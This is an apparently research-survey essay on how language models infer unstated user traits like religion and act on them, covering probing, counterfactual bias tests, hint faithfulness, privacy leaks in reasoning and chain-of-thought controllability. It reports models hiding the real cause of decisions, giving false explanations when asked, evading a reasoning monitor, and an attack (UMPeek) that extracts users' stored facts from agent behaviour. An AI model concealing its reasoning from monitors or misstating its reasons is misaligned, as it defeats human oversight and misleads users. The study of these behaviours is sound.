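A model's guess about a user affects its answer even when the guess is wrong. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the model's guesses instead of the users' real attributes. They gave three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters about 58,000 texts, roughly half real chats and half adversarial prompts, and asked multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user. Five were demographic: gender, continent, education, political orientation and income. The rest included trust in AI, emotional state and whether the user meant harm.

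They then trained two small maps between activations and a summary of the user. The first, $A$, compresses the activations $h_T$ from a conversation into a list of 128 numbers. The second, $B$, adds that list to the activations $h_S$ of another copy of the same model:

$$v=A\,h_T,\qquad \tilde h_S=h_S+B\,v$$

The second copy receives the multiple-choice question but not the conversation. Training adjusts $A$ and $B$ until the second copy's answers match the first copy's. The second copy gets information about the user only through $v$, so $v$ has to contain the first copy's guesses.

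Linear probes on $v$ predicted those guesses with a macro F1 of 0.66 to 0.68, against 0.32 for random vectors. The probes weren't compared with word counts, so the text could explain some of this too. The steering results are harder to explain that way. Pushing $v$ towards a different guess changed 78% of Llama's answers about the user, while random pushes of the same size changed 13%. The figures were 51% and 27% for Qwen3, and 44% and 15% for OLMo 3. However, changing one attribute in Llama also changed 37% of the answers about the other twelve.

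One of these guesses, about the user's intent, affected whether Llama refused harmful requests. It refused 98% of a set of these requests, but 62% when the researchers shifted its guess about intent towards benign. It refused 87% when they instead changed its guess about gender or pushed its activations in a random direction. Intent is not a sensitive trait like religion, but the result shows that a guess about the user can change the response to an identical request. Holmov and colleagues argue that suppressing the explicit statement of such a judgment "need not remove its influence" and may make the user model harder to inspect, but they did not test this by training a model to suppress such statements.

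They also trained probes on prompts where the user states the attribute, such as "I don't have much money", in the style of Neplenbroek and colleagues' 2025 study. These probes had a macro F1 of 0.98 or 0.99 on similar prompts, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on guesses from natural conversations, where chance is about 0.34. A developer who trained a probe on users who say they are Muslim might therefore find nothing in the meal-plan conversation and wrongly conclude that the model hasn't inferred the user's religion.

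Other methods try to avoid choosing a direction in advance. According to Holmov and colleagues, the research lab Transluce trained a second language model to report what the activations contain about the user. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced individual *neurons*, the units of the network. A user tells Llama 3.1 something about themselves, such as that they lift heavy weights, and asks for the fact box of an imaginary Wikipedia biography. The researchers fill in the box up to the gender field and let the model continue. If it writes "Male", they work backwards from that word to estimate how much each neuron contributed to it.

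Some neurons separated the genders almost perfectly, and automatic descriptions of several of them mentioned gender. But Arora and colleagues call the set-up relatively contrived because it forces the model to state its guess. They also found that the guesses do not appear at a fixed token position, so a probe that reads only one position could miss them.

### Real conversations

Probes score much lower when the users are real. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, used two collections of real conversations with self-reported attributes. One of them, PRISM, has 8,011 conversations from 1,500 people in 75 countries and includes their religion. They trained linear probes on Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, and put all of each person's conversations in either the training set or the test set so that a probe couldn't succeed by recognizing someone's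 writing.

In some of the later layers, the probes generally did only a little better than guessing. The best macro F1 was around 0.4 when they classified users into all the groups in an attribute, and around 0.7 when they classified them into two groups of equal size. English proficiency was the easiest attribute to predict, so the scores for religion were no higher than these.

They also asked a larger model, Kimi K2.6, to guess the attributes directly, with its reasoning mode off. It beat the baseline of always choosing the most common answer only for gender and English proficiency. For religion, it was right 58.8% of the time, compared with 59.9% for the baseline.

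These results make it less likely that every chatbot works out its user's religion from one ordinary conversation. They provide little evidence about conversations with strong cues, such as a request to plan meals around dawn and sunset. Most PRISM conversations lack such cues, and a few requests where the inference is easy may barely change an average over thousands of chats about politics or travel. The probed models are also small. Staab and colleagues got far better guesses from GPT-4, though they tested other attributes and told the model to profile the writer.

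PRISM users of different religions, ages and regions chose different topics, and non-Christian users discussed the Israel–Palestine conflict more often. A probe could therefore score above chance on religion by detecting the topic. Neplenbroek and colleagues compared their probes with random and majority guessing but not with predictions based on word counts, so even the modest scores may partly reflect the wording of the conversations.

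### Health, religion and sexual orientation

The probing studies mostly cover attributes other than the three that matter most here.

| Study | Demographic attributes probed | Health | Religion | Orientation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Age, gender, education, socioeconomic status | No | No | No |
| Neplenbroek and colleagues (2025) | Age, gender, race, socioeconomic status | No | No | No |
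| Holmov and colleagues | Gender, continent, education, politics, income | No | No | No |
| Arora and colleagues (neurons) | Gender | No | No | No |
| Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) | Age, gender, ethnicity, education and others | No | Yes | No |

Of the three, only religion has a result, and it is weak. The Wikipedia fact boxes also have a field for religion, but Arora and colleagues report only on gender. Chen and colleagues dropped non-binary users from their data partly because the generated conversations confused non-binary gender with sexual orientation. A probe trained on such conversations might pick up whatever the model that wrote them associates with gay people, which real gay users may rarely mention.

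A useful test of a probe for health conditions would need people who report a diagnosis separately and whose messages contain only indirect signs of it, such as mentions of carbohydrate counts and sugary snacks in the case of diabetes. Someone who asks about insulin has nearly stated the condition, so a probe that detects diabetes in that message shows very little about what the model infers.

### Probing before and after a penalty

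None of these studies penalizes a model's reasoning and then probes the model again. To do that for religion, a researcher would train two copies of a model on the same tasks with the same grader, penalize only one for mentioning a user's religion in its chain of thought, and then probe both. The unpenalized copy matters because any further training changes the activations, partly in ways unrelated to the penalty.

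The original model and all its copies should process the same conversations, because a change in data can lower a probe's score even when the model's representation is no worse. In one of Garg's experiments, a small model's probe score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 when the data changed. The new data contained less information, and the probe recovered about the same share of what was available, 78% before and 82% after.

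The researcher should first read the activations at the end of the user's message, before any reasoning, because later the original model may have just written "Ramadan", and a probe would detect that word. Inferences that take several written steps won't exist yet, so the researcher should take a second reading at the end of the reasoning, with a text baseline that also counts the words in the reasoning. Adding a sentence like "I think the religion of this user is" also measures whether the model can still make the inference when prompted.

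Each copy of the model needs a newly trained probe. If the old probe fails and a new one succeeds, training has moved the information without removing it. If a linear probe fails, a more flexible one might succeed, but a control task then has to show that the probe isn't just memorizing. A failed probe at one token is weak evidence of removal, because the model may encode a guess about the user at a different position.

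Interpreting a probe's score requires comparing it with the text baseline. In an invented example, half the users are Muslim, a classifier using only word counts scores 0.70, and the best possible score is 0.90.

| | Probe accuracy | Share of the room above the text |
|---|---|---|
| Before the penalty | 0.86 | 80% |
| After, case A | 0.84 | 70% |
| After, case B | 0.71 | 5% |

In case B, nearly all of the probe's accuracy is available from the words alone, which the penalty does not touch. The probe still beats guessing by 21 points, so someone without the baseline might report that the inference had survived. In case A, most of the information beyond the words remains. The two-point drop could be chance because, with 500 test conversations, an accuracy of 0.84 is uncertain by about three points either way.

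A probe trained on the activations can also score about the same as one trained on the words even when the activations contain a real inference. The activations may have lost some of the wording, and that loss can cancel out what the inference adds. Garg's remedy is to train a probe on the words and the activations together and measure how much better it does than one trained on the words alone.

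The ceiling is hard to know for real people, because nobody can say how much a given message reveals about someone's religion. Garg sets it to 1 for most published language-model probes, which makes a probe's share look smaller. With invented users, a researcher could fix how often each cue occurs and calculate the ceiling exactly. For example, if users' two cues imply a 77% chance of diabetes, even a perfect reader would be right about them only 77% of the time. But invented users bring back the problem of deliberately written cues, so it would make sense to run the test on both real and invented users.

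Whatever the probe finds, the researcher still has to check the meal plans. In case A, the researcher needs to compare pushes along religion with random pushes of the same size and with pushes along an unrelated attribute. If only the pushes along religion add or remove pork, the penalized model can still act on an inference it no longer writes down. If the plans for the fasting user and the user in the meal-timing study already differ without any push, that would suggest the model does act on the inference. In case B, the same difference would point to a proxy effect or to an inference that the probe missed.

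## Unstated attributes that change a model's decisions

Comparing the fasting user's meal plans with those of the user in the meal-timing study is a *counterfactual test*. A researcher changes one attribute in the input, keeps the rest the same and compares the outputs. If the model writes out its reasoning, the researcher can also check whether it mentions the attribute. The test doesn't need access to activations, so it works on commercial models. Researchers have mostly used it on decisions about applicants for jobs, loans and university places. They found that changing an applicant's religion, race or gender changed some decisions, while the model's written reasoning gave other grounds. No developer is reported to have trained these models to keep such attributes out of their reasoning.

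Models can also pass direct tests of bias and still treat groups differently. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 ambiguous questions that invite stereotyped answers, and 98% of the time it correctly replied that it lacked the information to answer. But when it had to divide invitations between two friends, it tended to send the Jewish friend to a religious service and the Christian friend to a party. Across eight models, decisions tended to go against people with mental illnesses and in favour of gay candidates. The prompts named the groups, so the models did not have to infer them.

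### What counts as an unverbalized bias

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the counterfactual test and added a check of the reasoning. They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast, on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. One language model read 30 applications of each type, without seeing any decisions, and proposed attributes that might affect them. Another wrote two versions of each application that differed in one attribute.

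An attribute is an *unverbalized bias* if changing it flips decisions significantly more often in one direction than in the other, and the model cites it as a justification in its reasoning in at most 30% of the pairs where the decision flipped. Repeating the attribute from the application doesn't count as citing it, but dismissing it as "not a factor" does. "Bias" here means a systematic shift, which may or may not be unfair.

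For the first condition, the researchers used McNemar's test, which ignores every pair that got the same decision twice. If $b$ pairs flip in one direction and $c$ in the other, the usual form of the statistic is

$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

Suppose the decision changes in 100 pairs. If the changes split 50–50 between the two directions, the test statistic is zero. If they split 70–30, it is 16, which would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 times. Testing many attributes produces false alarms, so the researchers divided the usual 5% significance level by the number of attributes they tested.

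The two versions also have to differ only in the intended attribute. A judge model rejected 42% of the proposed attributes for failing this standard. For instance, the longer résumés also listed more accomplishments, so a preference for them might have been reasonable.

The researchers tested the method on known biases by instructing Gemma 3 27B to favour certain loan applicants, either openly or without mentioning the preference in its reasoning. The method found 34 of the 40 hidden biases and correctly excluded all 40 open ones. It missed the other six because the detector wrongly classified the reasoning as citing the attribute.

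### Religion in a loan application

In the loan task, one sentence about religious affiliation changed some of Claude Sonnet 4's decisions. Claude approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants from majority religions ($p\approx 9\times10^{-7}$, over 2,500 inputs). It cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem for one applicant and as outweighed by good credit for the other.

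A single pair like that is weak evidence because the researchers sampled responses with some randomness, so a decision can flip even if religion has no effect. The gap and the $p$-value together imply that roughly 350 pairs flipped, about 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against it, and the evidence for an effect is the difference of about 90.

This also affects how to read the 12.4%, which is about 43 of the 350 pairs. If religion caused only the 90 surplus flips and chance caused the rest, Claude had no religious influence to disclose in most of the pairs. Even if all 43 citations came from those 90 flips, Claude gave other grounds for about half of them.

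The size of the effect is uncertain. The published 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 7.0 points, although it was calculated with a method for two independent groups, which doesn't use the pairing.

The results table marks religion as "verbalized" for the other six models, but that doesn't show that religion changed their decisions. According to the caption, the label means that an attribute had a significant effect and the model's reasoning cited it. But the method discards many attributes because the reasoning cited them, before testing whether they have any effect.

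An older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, did show a similar pattern. When Arcuschin and colleagues adapted an earlier study of religious bias to loan decisions, the model approved Muslim applicants 3.2 percentage points more often than Christian applicants and 4.2 points more often than Jewish applicants. Religion appeared in its reasoning 9% and 6% of the time, respectively. These effects were significant in English but not in Arabic or Russian.

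These loan cases show that a model can use a sensitive attribute without citing it. But the model didn't have to infer the religion in any of them, because the application stated it.

### When a name is the only clue

Some of the other tests do use cues. In the hiring task, the researchers signalled race mainly by changing names, for example from Brad to Jamal. Five of the seven models favoured Black-sounding names by about 3 to 5 points and usually didn't cite race.

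Models differ greatly in how often they mention such clues. The university task shows this best, because the researchers also counted citations in responses to the original, unaltered applications:

| Attribute cited in the reasoning | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived minority race | 67.5% | 6.0% | 1.0% |
| Ethnicity suggested by the name | 23.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

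Grok wrote a sensitive inference into its reasoning when it described one applicant as "likely underrepresented minority based on name". GPT-4.1 rarely wrote anything similar, yet it admitted applicants 2.6 points more often when the researchers altered the application to suggest a racial minority. Arcuschin and colleagues write that the bias operates identically in the two models, but their method doesn't support this because they dropped the attribute for Grok before measuring any effect.

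GPT-4.1's result could reflect concealment or a proxy effect. A counterfactual test can't distinguish the two because it covers only inputs and outputs. Karvonen and Marks reduced hiring bias by editing models' internal representations of race and gender, which is some evidence for concealment in similar tasks.

Models cite most of the attributes that researchers propose. Of the 152 attributes in Claude's loan run, the method dropped 127 because Claude cited them too often, found no significant effect for 22 and reported three as unverbalized biases. But the 152 include ordinary lending criteria such as income and collateral, and the fact that Claude cites those doesn't show that it would cite religion when religion affects its decision.

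### From applicants to users

A model that screens applicants evaluates them on someone else's behalf, but a chatbot rarely accepts or rejects the user it talks to. Any influence of an unstated attribute on the user would therefore usually appear in the content or tone of the chatbot's advice. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no decision with another measure, such as how often something is mentioned. Counting the meal plans that contain pork would be a similar measure.

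Kearney and colleagues compared the answers that users of different identities received in applications including medical advice and eligibility for government benefits. They found effects of ethnicity and gender, and answers from Llama 3 and Qwen3 were also particularly sensitive to users' age, religion and region. This study is closer to the chatbot case, but comparing answers doesn't show whether a model stated the reason for the difference.

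*DAIQ* (2025) tests whether models silently use inferences about the person asking. The researchers had models infer a user's gender from a question alone. They then compared each model's ordinary answer with the answers it gave when told that the user was a man or a woman. The ordinary answers were modestly but consistently closer in meaning to the answers for the gender the model had inferred.

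This fits a model that guesses the user's gender and adapts its answer without saying so. But, as with miso soup, the model may only associate the question's topic with men or women, without guessing the user's gender while it answers. Steering could help distinguish between these explanations.

### Planted hints

Researchers have to infer the influence of religion or race from many decisions, but the influence of a hint is easier to identify. A researcher asks a model the same multiple-choice question twice, adding a hint the second time, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the change, and faithful reasoning should mention the hint.

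Anthropic researchers used this method in 2025 with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in that study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Young then tested the same kinds of hint on 12 open-weight reasoning models, with 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

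These rates depend partly on the classification method. In a companion analysis, Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates up to 12.9 points apart. For *sycophancy* hints, which appeal to someone's opinion, agreement between two of the methods was barely better than chance.

Young's keyword search found hint-related words in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) breaks this down by type of hint and reports that such words appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer in 62.7% of the cases influenced by hints involving unethical information, compared with 38.7% for sycophancy hints. Keywords are a crude measure, but if the pattern is right, most acknowledgments are in the reasoning, which a reasoning penalty would target.

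Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested 11 models with hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. One experiment compared seven kinds:

| Hint | Model chose the hinted answer | Model mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|
| A user who is usually correct believes it | 45.5% | 43.6% |
| A textbook gives it | 40.9% | 71.8% |
| A tag marks it as verified | 15.5% | 40.0% |
| An expert marked it | 14.5% | 56.4% |
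| A high-confidence label | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Most people chose it | 9.1% | 54.5% |
| A system message confirms it | 8.2% | 39.1% |

Mehta concludes that models follow hints about user preferences most often and report them least. The table supports the first claim, but models mentioned three other kinds of hint less often, though they also followed those much less often. The user-preference hint also describes what someone believes about the answer and reveals nothing about the user's health or religion.

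In Mehta's main experiment, models mentioned only 20.7% of hints unprompted, but when asked afterwards whether they had noticed one, they said yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta's term for this gap, deliberate omission, is too strong because the 20.7% rate is calculated from a set of responses that includes many where the model ignored the hint and answered correctly, so it had no influence to report. The follow-up question may also make models more likely to say yes. In a separate test, when Mehta instructed models to check questions for hints and report any they found, they reported hints in 68.2% of questions that had none.

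A model that often cites an artificial hint, such as one from a professor, may still not mention a natural bias, such as one based on an applicant's ethnicity. Chua and Evans found that reasoning models cited artificial cues 59% of the time, compared with 7% for non-reasoning models. Arcuschin and colleagues tested whether this advantage extends to natural biases by comparing two models built on the same base, one of which had been through reinforcement learning for reasoning. In the loan task, both models cited about 97% of the attributes that had a significant effect, and both had three unverbalized biases.

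### Asking the model why

A dietitian who notices that a meal plan has no pork could ask why. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted a sentence into a model's reasoning before it answered, so they knew at least one cause of the answer. When the task was to list the century's five greatest scientists, they inserted an instruction to avoid Einstein, with either an absurd reason (hatred of humans) or a plausible one (pseudoscientists have co-opted his name).

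The inserted sentences worked. Across 50 such lists, the expected item appeared over 99% of the time without an insertion and between 7% and 44% of the time with one. The researchers then asked why the item was missing:

| Model | Admitted the absurd reason | Admitted the plausible reason |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |

When asked, the models left out the reason that appeared in their reasoning and usually gave another, such as wanting to cover a variety of fields. A model's own account of a missing ingredient is therefore poor evidence of what caused the omission. But the experiment tests later explanations, not whether the original reasoning was faithful. The researchers also wrote the sentence giving the reason themselves, and a model might be more willing to report reasoning it had produced on its own.

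### Recovering hidden information from choices

A model's choices can reveal what it knows about a user, even if the model never states it. In *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built UMPeek, an attack on agents that store information about a user and deal with other people on that user's behalf. The attacker, who could be a colleague or a service provider, can't see the stored information or ask for it, but can send ordinary requests and observe what the agent does.

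UMPeek looks for choices that the request left open. If the attacker asks for a restaurant without mentioning diet and the agent suggests only vegetarian places, UMPeek hypothesizes that the user is vegetarian. It repeats the request to see whether the pattern holds, then tries a different task, such as arranging catering. A vegetarian menu supports the hypothesis, and a meat-heavy one contradicts it. UMPeek accepts a claim only if it has enough support and no contradictions.

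Across four benchmarks and three memory systems, the UMPeek attack recovered stored facts with an F1 score of 0.619, compared with 0.100 for the best of seven other attacks. On a subset of the data, UMPeek scored 0.651 with about 15 follow-ups, each chosen based on earlier answers, while a fixed list of about the same length scored 0.281. On three commercial memory services, it averaged 0.500 with at most three requests. That test covered only 20 facts per service, and the researchers had already confirmed that the service had stored each one.

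Li and colleagues use "user model" to mean the information an agent stores or assembles for a decision, not a representation in a language model's activations. Some replies also revealed this information in words. One recommended an aquarium because calm aquatic environments help the user focus. So the attack doesn't rely on choices alone, and it also doesn't show that a model inferred anything sensitive from cues. But if a model used an unstated guess about a user's religion in the same way, it could expose the guess by leaving pork out of meal plans, restaurant suggestions and catering orders.

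The defences that Li and colleagues tested show why cleaning up the text isn't enough. Two of them screened each reply before the agent released it. After 16 follow-ups, UMPeek recovered about 65% as much with one of these defences, and 90% as much with the other, as it did with no defence. A third defence compared each choice with the one the agent would have made without personalization and withheld choices that revealed too much. This reduced recovery further, to an average F1 of 0.187, but also made the agent less useful, because the same fit that makes a dinner suggestion useful to a vegetarian also reveals that they are vegetarian.

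### The baseline for a reasoning penalty

Suppose a developer penalizes Claude Sonnet 4 for mentioning religion in loan decisions, then finds that it still approves minority-religion applicants 3.7 percentage points more often, now without ever citing religion. The penalty would have hidden little of religion's influence, because Claude cited religion in only 12.4% of flipped decisions before the penalty.

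As with probes, the developer therefore needs to compare the model with a copy trained without the penalty. If citations disappear and the gap stays the same, the penalty has hidden the part of the influence that the model used to state. If the gap shrinks, the penalty has probably weakened the influence as well. The gap could also grow if writing that demographic details are irrelevant helps a model disregard them. Grok sometimes described such details as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting", and a penalty could stop a model from writing this.

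This comparison requires many test pairs because the effects are small. The 52 unverbalized biases that Arcuschin and colleagues report average 3.4 points and range from 1.5 to 6.0. They calculate that a test of one attribute on 1,600 pairs can reliably detect a gap of about 3.1 points if a fifth of the pairs flip. Detecting a change between two copies is harder because both measurements are noisy. Under the same assumptions, a developer would need about 2,300 pairs per copy for an 80% chance of detecting that a 3.7-point gap had disappeared, and about four times as many to detect that it had halved.

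## Teaching models to keep private details out of their reasoning

Instead of using a reward penalty, a developer could try to keep sensitive inferences out of the chain of thought by telling the model to omit them or training it on examples of reasoning without them. Researchers have tried similar approaches with private details stated in the prompt, such as an age or a diagnosis, and counted how often those details still appeared in the reasoning. Instructions mostly failed, training on examples worked better, and OpenAI's newest models follow instructions about their reasoning far more often than older ones. None of these studies tests whether a model still makes an inference that it no longer writes down.

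### Telling the model not to

In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) gave models invented user profiles with 26 fields, including name, age and health conditions. In each prompt, they described an errand, such as booking a restaurant table or a medical appointment, and asked whether the model should share one of the fields. They also instructed the model to replace private details in its reasoning with placeholders, such as the word "name" in angle brackets.

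The models mostly ignored this instruction. Of eight reasoning models, six used a placeholder in less than 1% of their chains of thought, QwQ-32B did so in 1.1%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 5.4%. Depending on the model, between 19% and 78% of the chains contained at least one private detail. The low placeholder counts overstate the failure, because reasoning that never mentions the user's age doesn't need a placeholder for it. For example, s1-32B used placeholders in 0.75% of its chains, but about 81% of its chains contained no private details.

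Green and colleagues read 100 of the leaking chains. In about three quarters of them, the model had simply recalled the field it was asked about, as in "The user's age is 34." Questions about someone's age tend to produce this kind of recall. A request for a meal plan isn't a question about religion, so the leak rates may not apply to requests like that.

Writing about private details also seemed to have a benefit. When the researchers made three models reason for 1,050 tokens instead of 175, private details appeared in the reasoning about 12 percentage points more often, but the answers leaked inappropriate details about 10 points less often. The researchers think the extra reasoning made the models reconsider whether to share anything, including details they should have shared. If so, a model that can't write about a detail in its reasoning might be more likely to reveal it inappropriately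 in its answer.

Instructions did no better in a study of newer models. In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, Otroshi Shahreza (2026) simulated assistants for organizations including a hospital, a tax office and a health insurer. The *system prompt*, the standing instructions from whoever runs the assistant, contained three invented people's records and a rule against disclosing anyone's data to someone else. One of the three then asked about another. In 3% to 49% of complete replies, depending on the model, protected details appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer.

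Adding the sentence "Do not repeat any personal data in your reasoning either" did not significantly reduce these hidden leaks in any of the models, which came from four families. Olmo 3.1 32B Think rarely leaked records in its answers but exposed them in either its reasoning or its answer in half of its replies, so checking only the answers would have missed most of the leaks.

### Erasing details before the answer

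Green and colleagues also let a model finish reasoning, used a detector to replace every private detail in the reasoning with a placeholder, and then had the model write its answer. On average across the eight models, the answers shared 8.1 points fewer of the details that they should have shared, such as a patient's age when writing to a doctor. The proportion of cases without an inappropriate disclosure, such as giving a restaurant the person's age, rose by only 3.1 points.

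Erasing the details from the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B made no difference to the privacy of their answers. Another experiment showed that this was because the two models consistently relied on the personal data in the prompt rather than the version in their reasoning. In theory, a penalty on reasoning is less effective when a model can draw on the user's messages directly in this way. A developer could delete every mention of Ramadan from such a model's reasoning, and the model could still use the meal hours in the request when writing the menu.

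### Training on rewritten reasoning

Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, treat these leaks as a failure to follow instructions. They used *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate examples and receives no reward. To make the examples, they took DeepSeek-R1's solutions to school mathematics problems and had another model rewrite the reasoning to follow a randomly chosen instruction. An instruction could set a format, such as bullet points, a type of reasoning, such as deduction, or a style, such as the voice of Jack Sparrow. None of the instructions were about privacy. Each example contained the problem, the instruction, the rewritten reasoning and DeepSeek-R1's original answer.

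The smallest dataset had 1,000 examples with instructions about the reasoning only. Models trained on it followed instructions better in their reasoning but worse in their answers. The researchers therefore trained two *adapters*, small sets of extra weights that a developer can add to a model or remove. One adapter is active while the model reasons, and the other replaces it before the answer.

They tested six models on two privacy benchmarks. In PasswordEval, the system prompt contains confidential information and a password. The model should reveal the information only to users who give the password, and should keep both out of its reasoning. PEEP uses conversations between users and chatbots in which annotators have marked private details. The privacy scores below, from before and after training, are 100% minus the rate of leaks in the reasoning.

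| Model | Privacy, PasswordEval | Privacy, PEEP | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 26% → 22% | 19% → 42% | 28% → 15% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 14% → 45% | 14% → 61% | 41% → 22% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 13% → 79% | 20% → 54% | 41% → 23% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 12% → 90% | 18% → 86% | 45% → 28% |
| Phi 4 3.8B | 12% → 54% | 17% → 73% | 35% → 20% |
| Phi 4 14B | 75% → 92% | 0% → 72% | 41% → 26% |

When leaks in the answers were also counted, privacy improved by an average of 21.7 points on PasswordEval and 22.7 on PEEP, though the smallest model got worse on PasswordEval. The average gains are impressive for training on a few thousand examples about format and style.

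All six models' mathematics scores fell by 14 to 19 points after training. Puerto and colleagues suspect that the small dataset caused some overfitting. They also cite earlier evidence of a trade-off between reasoning well and following instructions. Training had mixed effects on usefulness in the privacy benchmarks. When given the right password, Qwen 3 14B correctly revealed the information 83% of the time, up from 73% before training, while Qwen 3 4B fell from 78% to 62%.

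The 83% figure is evidence about hidden use. After training, Qwen 3 14B rarely wrote the password or the confidential information in its reasoning, but it usually still gave the information to users who were entitled to it. In most of those cases, the model probably took the information straight from the prompt. The training removed a detail from the reasoning without stopping the model from using it, which is what the benchmark rewards. If training had the same effect on an inference about a user's religion, it would hide the inference while the model continued to use it.

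Applying this recipe to sensitive inferences could even teach a model to conceal them, because the researchers rewrote the reasoning but kept the original answers. Suppose a developer rewrites "probably Ramadan; avoid pork" as a passage about carbohydrates but leaves the pork-free meal plan unchanged. The model then learns to produce a plan that fits the user's religion without mentioning religion in its reasoning. To teach the model to ignore the inference, the developer would have to rewrite the plans too.

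Swapping adapters also makes the training less likely to weaken the inference itself. A reasoning penalty might change more than the wording, mainly because the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer. With swapped adapters, the model writes the answer without the weights that keep private details out of its reasoning.

The benchmarks wouldn't detect any of this. Puerto and colleagues counted a leak only when the exact text of an annotated secret appeared, so they would have missed a diagnosis described in other words.

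### How well models control what they write

Privacy researchers see models' failure to follow instructions about their reasoning as a defect, but OpenAI has called it "a feature, not a bug". A model that can't leave a word out of its reasoning when told to probably can't hide a plan there either. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from March 2026, introduced a test of how well models follow such instructions, an ability OpenAI calls *controllability*. The test has more than 13,000 tasks, each combining a benchmark problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as avoiding certain relevant words, using only lowercase letters or adding a given word to every sentence.

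OpenAI tested 13 models. The best frontier model followed the instruction in 15.4% of its chains of thought, and the worst in 0.1%. These scores combine all types of instruction, so they don't show how often a model can avoid a named word. Many models wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the rule, then kept breaking it. In a small pilot with two open models, the few chains of thought that avoided a forbidden word were still close to it in meaning, though any reasoning on the same topic might be.

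Larger models controlled their reasoning somewhat better in OpenAI's tests, while longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning made control worse. One 7-billion-parameter model's score fell more than tenfold as it trained on mathematics. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores slightly.

These results were out of date within six months. Longer reasoning is harder to control, so OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares chains of thought of similar length. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction only 1.7% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol managed 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. Astra did better on all eight types of instruction. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra complied in 93% of cases and Sol in 48%.

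The earlier finding about reinforcement learning doesn't seem to hold generally either. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, report that reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase controllability. Developers therefore can't count on further training to keep controllability low.

In one example, OpenAI asked GPT-5.5 and Astra which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and instructed them to think about anything else. GPT-5.5's reasoning contained a complaint about the constraint, followed by the name William Clark. Astra's reasoning described sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug near a window, and then Astra gave the correct answer. Nothing in its reasoning pointed to the official, so Astra must have recalled the name without writing it there.

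The result was different for harder tasks. OpenAI gave Astra mathematics problems that took it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, and told it to solve them secretly while doing a programming job. A monitor with access to all of the model's writing and actions detected the secret work every time. OpenAI concludes that Astra probably can't hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. This fits the distinction between inferences that need written steps and inferences that don't, such as guessing from two cues that a user has diabetes.

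Models can also solve a growing range of problems without a chain of thought. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that, without one, Astra can solve half of the competition problems that take people 30.9 minutes, and Sol can solve half of those that take 3.6 minutes, although Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

Astra sometimes writes less reasoning without being told to. In one test, OpenAI told it to break into a decoy system, and a monitor that read only its reasoning caught every successful attack. When a message mentioned the monitor but didn't ask the model to hide anything, the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks, and some attacks came with no written reasoning at all. Developers should worry about the same problem when a model stops mentioning a user's religion, because it may still act on it.

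Puerto and colleagues want developers to train models to follow instructions in their reasoning, which would help users who don't want their diagnosis repeated there. But the same skill could help a model leave out evidence of sabotage, which is why OpenAI wants it to stay rare. Puerto and colleagues used imitation partly because reward pressure might make reasoning less informative, but they didn't test whether their own training has that effect.

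### Details in the prompt and details the model infers

Methods for catching private details don't transfer easily to inferences. A program can search the reasoning for a password it has been given. But when a model infers from a request for a meal plan that the user is Muslim, the request doesn't contain the word "Muslim" to search for, and the model could refer to the religion in more neutral words. Replacing the religion's name with a placeholder doesn't help much either, because the reasoning can still use the inference to leave pork out of the plan.

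Otroshi Shahreza comes closest to testing whether a private fact affects the answer. In one experiment, users asked for something the model had to work out from another person's record, such as whether that person had a mental-health diagnosis. Each question was paired with two records that differed in one field, which changed the correct answer. A model that guesses, or always says no, will rarely get both right. Without reasoning, models answered both correctly in 2% to 26% of pairs. With reasoning, Qwen3 8B rose from 19% to 75% and Apertus 8B from 26% to 91%, while the Gemma 4 models almost stopped answering.

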